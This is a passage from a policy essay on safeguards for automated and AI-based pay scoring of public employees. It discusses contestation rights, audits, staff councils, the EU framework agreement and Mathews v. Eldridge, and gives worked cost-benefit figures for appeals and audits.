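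The objection is stronger for signals that are useful only while nobody tries to influence them. Police units that screen air passengers rely on such signals, and a ministry might too when it decides whose expenses to examine more closely. Pay scores seldom depend on them, and where they do, the employer can keep the unpredictable part secret, such as which files it will sample next month, and still explain last year's sample. A union that collected several hundred individual explanations could also estimate a secret formula fairly well, so an employer that relies on secrecy should expect to lose it after a few pay rounds.

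Openness can also help colleagues catch gaming, and a quota gives them good reason to try. In June 2013, almost a year before the scandal broke, an administrative assistant at the Phoenix hospital saw a wall chart that gave new patients' average wait as 36.8 days. The assistant knew of a veteran who had waited more than 60, and that was enough to prompt an email to several colleagues questioning how the hospital calculated its figures. The hospital did not correct them, and the truth came out only after two of its doctors complained to outside investigators.

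## Which guarantees have been proposed, and what would they cost?

Secrecy seldom prevents gaming, so cost is a better argument for an employer that wants to keep its procedures short. Explaining scores, hearing complaints and checking software all take paid time, and the money could go to bonuses instead. The main proposals differ on who should catch mistakes: the official being scored, an independent tester, the staff's representatives, or only the manager who would have rated the work anyway.

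### A right to be heard

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Citron examined software that decided who received public benefits. Programmers had changed the rules while turning them into code. Colorado's system asked food aid applicants whether they were beggars, and a glitch may have led it to apply illegal income limits to breast cancer patients. Applicants could not see the altered rules, and hearing officers tended to assume that the computer was right. Citron wanted the software to record the facts and rules behind every decision so that agencies could give people proper notice. She also wanted hearing officers to be warned about automation bias and to explain in writing how far they had relied on the computer.

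Such rights help most when the official knows something the employer doesn't. Testing a formula would never show that a survey result of 8% had been entered as 5%, but the head of employee relations would notice at once.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, want people to have a right to contest AI decisions in addition to system-wide regulation. They classify the possible versions in two ways. A rule fixes the details in advance, while a standard leaves them to whoever applies it. The law may also provide only a procedure, or state what makes a decision wrong as well. For a pay score, the four versions might read like this:

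| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Staff may contest a rating | Staff may contest a rating that is inaccurate or unfair |
| Rule | Staff may complain within 20 working days, and the employer must reply within 15 | The same, and the employer must correct any figure that differs from the original record |

The GDPR's right to contest an automated decision is a standard, whereas Injazati's limit of five working days is a rule. A rule gives the official certainty but can be harsh.

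### Testing and audit

Individual rights depend on someone noticing the mistake. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale argued that most people lack the time and expertise to use an explanation, so a law that relies on individuals to keep software in check gives false reassurance. They were more hopeful about placing duties on whoever runs the system, such as impact assessments and certification.

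*Accountable Algorithms*, also from 2017, by Kroll and colleagues, describes how an authority could prove that it applied the same rule to everyone without publishing the rule. Before the pay round, a ministry would run its scoring program through a cryptographic function and publish the result, a short string of characters that commits the ministry to that exact program. Afterwards it would publish a mathematical proof that this program had produced every score. Staff would then know that nobody had adjusted the weights after seeing the results. The proof alone would not reveal a bug present in the program from the start.

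Citron proposed a simpler check that could find such bugs. Independent experts invent cases, ordinary and odd, and work out the right answer to each. The agency runs the cases through the software before launch and again whenever the rules change. It keeps changing the cases so that suppliers cannot tailor their software to them. One case for a pay system might check that a vacancy filled faster than its target scores above 100%. Writing the cases costs money, but running them again costs almost nothing.

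Testing works well for formulas. For a language model that rates reports, nobody can calculate the right answer, so the ministry would first need a panel to rate a set of reports. A tester paid by the employer may also not look hard for faults that hurt only staff. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) wanted regulators to be able to test scoring systems and people to be able to challenge their scores.

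### Unions and staff councils

Courts hardly ever question an employer's choice of measure, so staff have to argue about it before the scheme starts. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that a system can comply with data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets. They want collective bargaining to cover how such systems are designed and introduced, because a union that hears about software shortly before it is installed has no real influence. They also cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting the workers improved job quality while preserving productivity gains.

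Under Germany's Federal Staff Representation Act, a federal authority already needs its staff council's agreement, not just consultation, before it introduces technical equipment designed to monitor staff behaviour or performance. Courts have read this to include equipment merely capable of such monitoring, so a formula like Injazati's would probably count even though the AI Act would not cover it. The staff council also has a say in appraisal guidelines. If the two sides cannot agree, the dispute goes to a conciliation board, though the government can override the board on matters central to its public responsibilities.

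In October 2022 unions and employers in central government agreed on minimum standards for the EU. TUNED and EUPAE's *European framework agreement of European social dialogue committee for central government administrations* covers appointed officials as well as contract staff. It gives them a right to "human-based redress" and involves their representatives before an AI system is introduced. Administrations must have access to the source code and must always keep the option of refusing a type of AI altogether.

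Four years later the signatories are still waiting for a directive to make the agreement binding. According to *Towards a Fair Digital Transition*, an article by USF, a union of European civil servants, the European Commission has tied the directive to its planned Quality Jobs Act. Aloisi and De Stefano report that the responsible vice-president hopes to adopt the Act in early December. The Commission can take its time, because when EPSU, the federation of European public service unions, sued over an earlier agreement, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission has almost complete discretion over what to do with such texts.

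Unions want that act to include a directive on AI at work. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, lists the demands of the European Trade Union Confederation, including a right to overturn automated decisions and access to relevant data for workers' representatives. The European Parliament's resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) would partly meet these demands. It would require employers to consult staff before introducing or updating a system that directly affects pay or evaluation. Workers' representatives could request a review of the whole system if they had a justified concern about a fault.

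The resolution's rule that only a human may change someone's pay nearly bans AI from setting pay, but a manager who approved whatever the model proposed might still comply. A stricter ban would prevent managers from seeing the model's rating. It would be cheaper to run than an audit, but it would give up anything a model does better than a manager and would not address typing errors in fixed formulas.

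Bargaining has its own weakness in individual disputes, because a staff council represents everyone, including the colleague who would lose a place if someone else's rating rose.

### The case for less procedure

Two supervisors rating the same person often disagree, human raters become more generous when money is at stake, and few officials formally contest their ratings. If a model does no worse than human raters, imposing heavy procedures only on AI scores would push ministries back towards managers' ratings, which may be less accurate and are harder to check. According to the Psyche essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, human review of even a simple algorithm tends to increase mistakes, and appeals can raise the overall error rate when they come from people better placed to bring them.

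It is right to compare AI scores with managers' ratings, but the small number of complaints about managers is poor evidence that they seldom make mistakes. Most of the people Michigan wrongly accused of fraud did not appeal either. If human ratings are unreliable, staff may need reasons and a review for those ratings as well as for AI scores. German officials already have both for appraisals that involve no software.

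### The test in Mathews v. Eldridge

The US Supreme Court considered a similar argument about cost in 1976. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency wrote to him that it thought his disability had ended, gave its reasons and invited him to respond. He replied in writing, and the agency stopped his benefits. He could have had a full hearing afterwards, but argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped.

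The Court disagreed. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), which reprints the judgment, gives the three factors that judges must weigh:

- what the person stands to lose
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and the probable value of a further safeguard
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative work the safeguard would add

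Eldridge's potential loss was serious but temporary, because he would receive back pay if he won. The risk of error seemed modest, since the decision rested mostly on doctors' reports and he could see the whole file and answer the agency's reasons. Holding hearings for everyone and paying ineligible people while they waited would be expensive, and the Court warned that this cost "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving".

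The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong, citing reversal rates from 3.3% overall to 58.6% for decisions taken to a hearing. The Court gave these figures limited weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal.

The test applies only when liberty or property is at stake, and a discretionary bonus usually counts as neither. European courts apply their own rules. The three factors can still help a government design a procedure.

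### How much may a safeguard cost?

If a government with 40,000 staff wrongly underpaid 2% of them by €2,000 each year, 800 people would lose a total of €1.6 million. Each 1% of these errors that a safeguard corrected would therefore be worth €16,000 a year.

| | Appeals that correct 10% | Pre-payment audit that corrects half |
|---|---|---|
| People who get the right pay | 80 | 400 |
| Money recovered, and so the most it can cost | €160,000 | €800,000 |
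| The same limit per member of staff | €4 | €20 |
| Loss that remains | €1,440,000 | €800,000 |

The 10% figure is close to the maximum that appeals could have caught in Michigan. The 50% figure is an optimistic guess, because the independent programmers who read the code behind Washington's teacher ratings missed the typo.

Whether the appeal route pays for itself depends on how many people use it. Suppose 100 of the underpaid staff appeal and 80 win, while 300 correctly paid colleagues appeal and lose. The route then breaks even at €400 an appeal, or eight hours of an official's time at €50 an hour. A committee of three that spent two hours on each case would use six of those hours, leaving two for the personnel officer who prepares the file. This calculation excludes the appellants' own time, which at ten hours each would cost €200,000, more than the €160,000 the appeals recover.

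A full hearing for every complaint would therefore fail the test, but a quick first check would pass it easily. If a personnel officer spent half an hour comparing the disputed figure with the original record, the check would cost €25 an appeal, or €10,000 for all 400, and would probably settle most cases of mistyped data.

The audit's budget of €20 a person pays for 24 minutes of checking each score by hand. If auditors checked only the 10,000 people closest to a band boundary and still found half of the costly errors, the same total budget would allow 96 minutes for each person. Recalculating every score by computer costs about the same for 4,000 staff as for 40,000, so the cost per person is lower in larger organisations. An audit that costs €100,000 and corrects half the errors breaks even at 5,000 staff. A ministry of 200 people would recover only €4,000 and would have to share an audit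 with other ministries that use the same system.

If the audit comes first and appeals then catch 10% of the 400 remaining errors, they recover €80,000, half as much as before. But only the official could notice some of those errors, such as work that nobody entered.

### What the sum leaves out

One omission is that a correction can also help people in later years. Citron observed that the Eldridge test suits safeguards whose cost recurs in every case, as the cost of a hearing does. When an expert finds a fault in software, correcting it helps everyone who comes later. Suppose an expert charges €30,000 to find a bug that causes 200 of the 800 underpayments and would otherwise last five years. At €2,000 a year each, those 200 people would lose €2 million, so the expert's fee is 1.5% of the losses. A judge who considers a single appeal compares the whole fee with one appellant's €2,000, which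 leaves out most of the benefit.

The table also assumes that the €2,000 is a one-off bonus. If it is a step on the pay scale that the official would otherwise miss for ten years, all the break-even figures are ten times higher, before discounting for the delay.

Other omissions make the safeguards look better than they are. Committees make mistakes, and if they wrongly granted a quarter of the 300 undeserved appeals, they would create 75 new errors while correcting 80 old ones. A finance ministry would also object that restoring someone's pay saves the government nothing. It counts as a benefit here only because the government owed the money.

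Some effects are hard to price. Underpaying the same group of women every year is worse than spreading the same loss at random, and a hearing may matter even to people who lose. The Supreme Court has said that financial cost alone does not decide which safeguards are required.

### Pay during a dispute

An employer could pay the disputed amount until the dispute ends, which would protect the official but encourage hopeless appeals. In Eldridge's case the Court expected most people to use every stage of review if their benefits continued meanwhile, and expected the government to recover little of the money. An employer can recover an overpayment more easily than a benefits agency can, by deducting it from later salary, but anyone just below a band boundary would still have a reason to appeal.

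For a bonus, it seems enough to pay the undisputed part on time and add the rest, with interest, if the official wins. The imagined government could set aside €160,000 of its bonus budget for this. But back pay cannot repair every loss. Dissenting in Mathews v. Eldridge, Justice William Brennan noted that after Eldridge's disability benefits were stopped, his family lost their home to foreclosure and had to sleep in one bed. If a disputed rating could lead to a dismissal or a layoff, the employer should wait for the outcome of the challenge before acting.

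### Who has to prove what?

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the burden of proof should fall on whoever operates the AI, not on the person contesting the decision. This is fair in principle because the employer holds the records. Taken literally, though, it would let anyone send a one-line complaint and force the employer to justify every figure, which would cost more than €400.

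The German approach, in which the official identifies the doubtful points and the employer proves the facts, is more sensible. A government could also tell its grievance committee to accept the official's figure if the employer cannot produce the record and no other evidence contradicts that figure. That would give the employer a good reason to keep its logs.

Validity errors are harder to contest because nobody can prove that a report deserves exactly 62 points. The employer could instead be required to show that it has tested the model on similar work, and someone who has not seen the score could rate the report again. If the official's job is so unusual that no such test exists, the model's score should not count.

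### Deadlines

A limit of five working days for filing a grievance, as under Injazati, would run out well before the GDPR's deadline for handing over data. The limit should therefore start when the official receives the records, not on the day of the notice. A short limit suits disputes about a manager's judgement, because memories fade and the employer has to close the ratings at some point. Documents can still prove a figure wrong years later, so the usual time limit for claiming unpaid salary would make more sense for disputes about figures.

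The employer needs a deadline too. In the 1970s, people in Eldridge's position waited 10 to 11 months between requesting a hearing and getting a decision, whereas the Platform Work Directive now gives platforms two weeks to answer a worker's request for a review. Missing the deadline also needs to have a consequence, such as automatically passing the dispute to an outside body, because otherwise a slow ministry gains by waiting until the official gives up.

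### Everyone else with the same error

When an appeal reveals a wrong figure, the committee should have to state whether the same cause could have affected other people. If it could, the employer should recalculate their scores, including those of staff who never appealed, missed the deadline or appealed and lost. For the bug that underpaid 200 people, this means repaying €400,000 a year instead of €2,000, so few finance ministries would adopt this rule voluntarily. Under the European Parliament's recommendations, workers' representatives could ask for such a review, and the employer might have to change the system or stop using it if a worker's case revealed that their rights had been infringed.

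A bug can also cause overpayments. Letting staff keep the extra money, as Washington's schools did, avoids a second round of appeals. This policy is expensive if the bug overpaid as many people as it underpaid, because the government then repays €400,000 a year to underpaid staff and recovers nothing from overpaid staff. Staff who falsified their own figures should have to return the money.

### Colleagues under a quota

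Under a strict quota, when an error keeps an official out of a band, a colleague gets that official's place. Moving the colleague down after the results are out would give them their own right to a hearing, and their appeal might then displace someone else. Letting corrected ratings exceed the quota would be much less disruptive. The 80 successful appeals in the imagined government amount to 0.2% of its staff, so a cap of 20% would become 20.2%. To stay within the cap, a government could keep a few places empty until the appeals end, but deserving staff would have to wait for those places.

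An audit before payment largely avoids this problem, because the employer can redo the ranking before anyone has received a rating. If the number of places is fixed, the 400 people whom the audit moves up will displace 400 others. The government's total spending on bonuses stays the same, but the €800,000 goes to staff who earned it instead of staff who would have received it by mistake.
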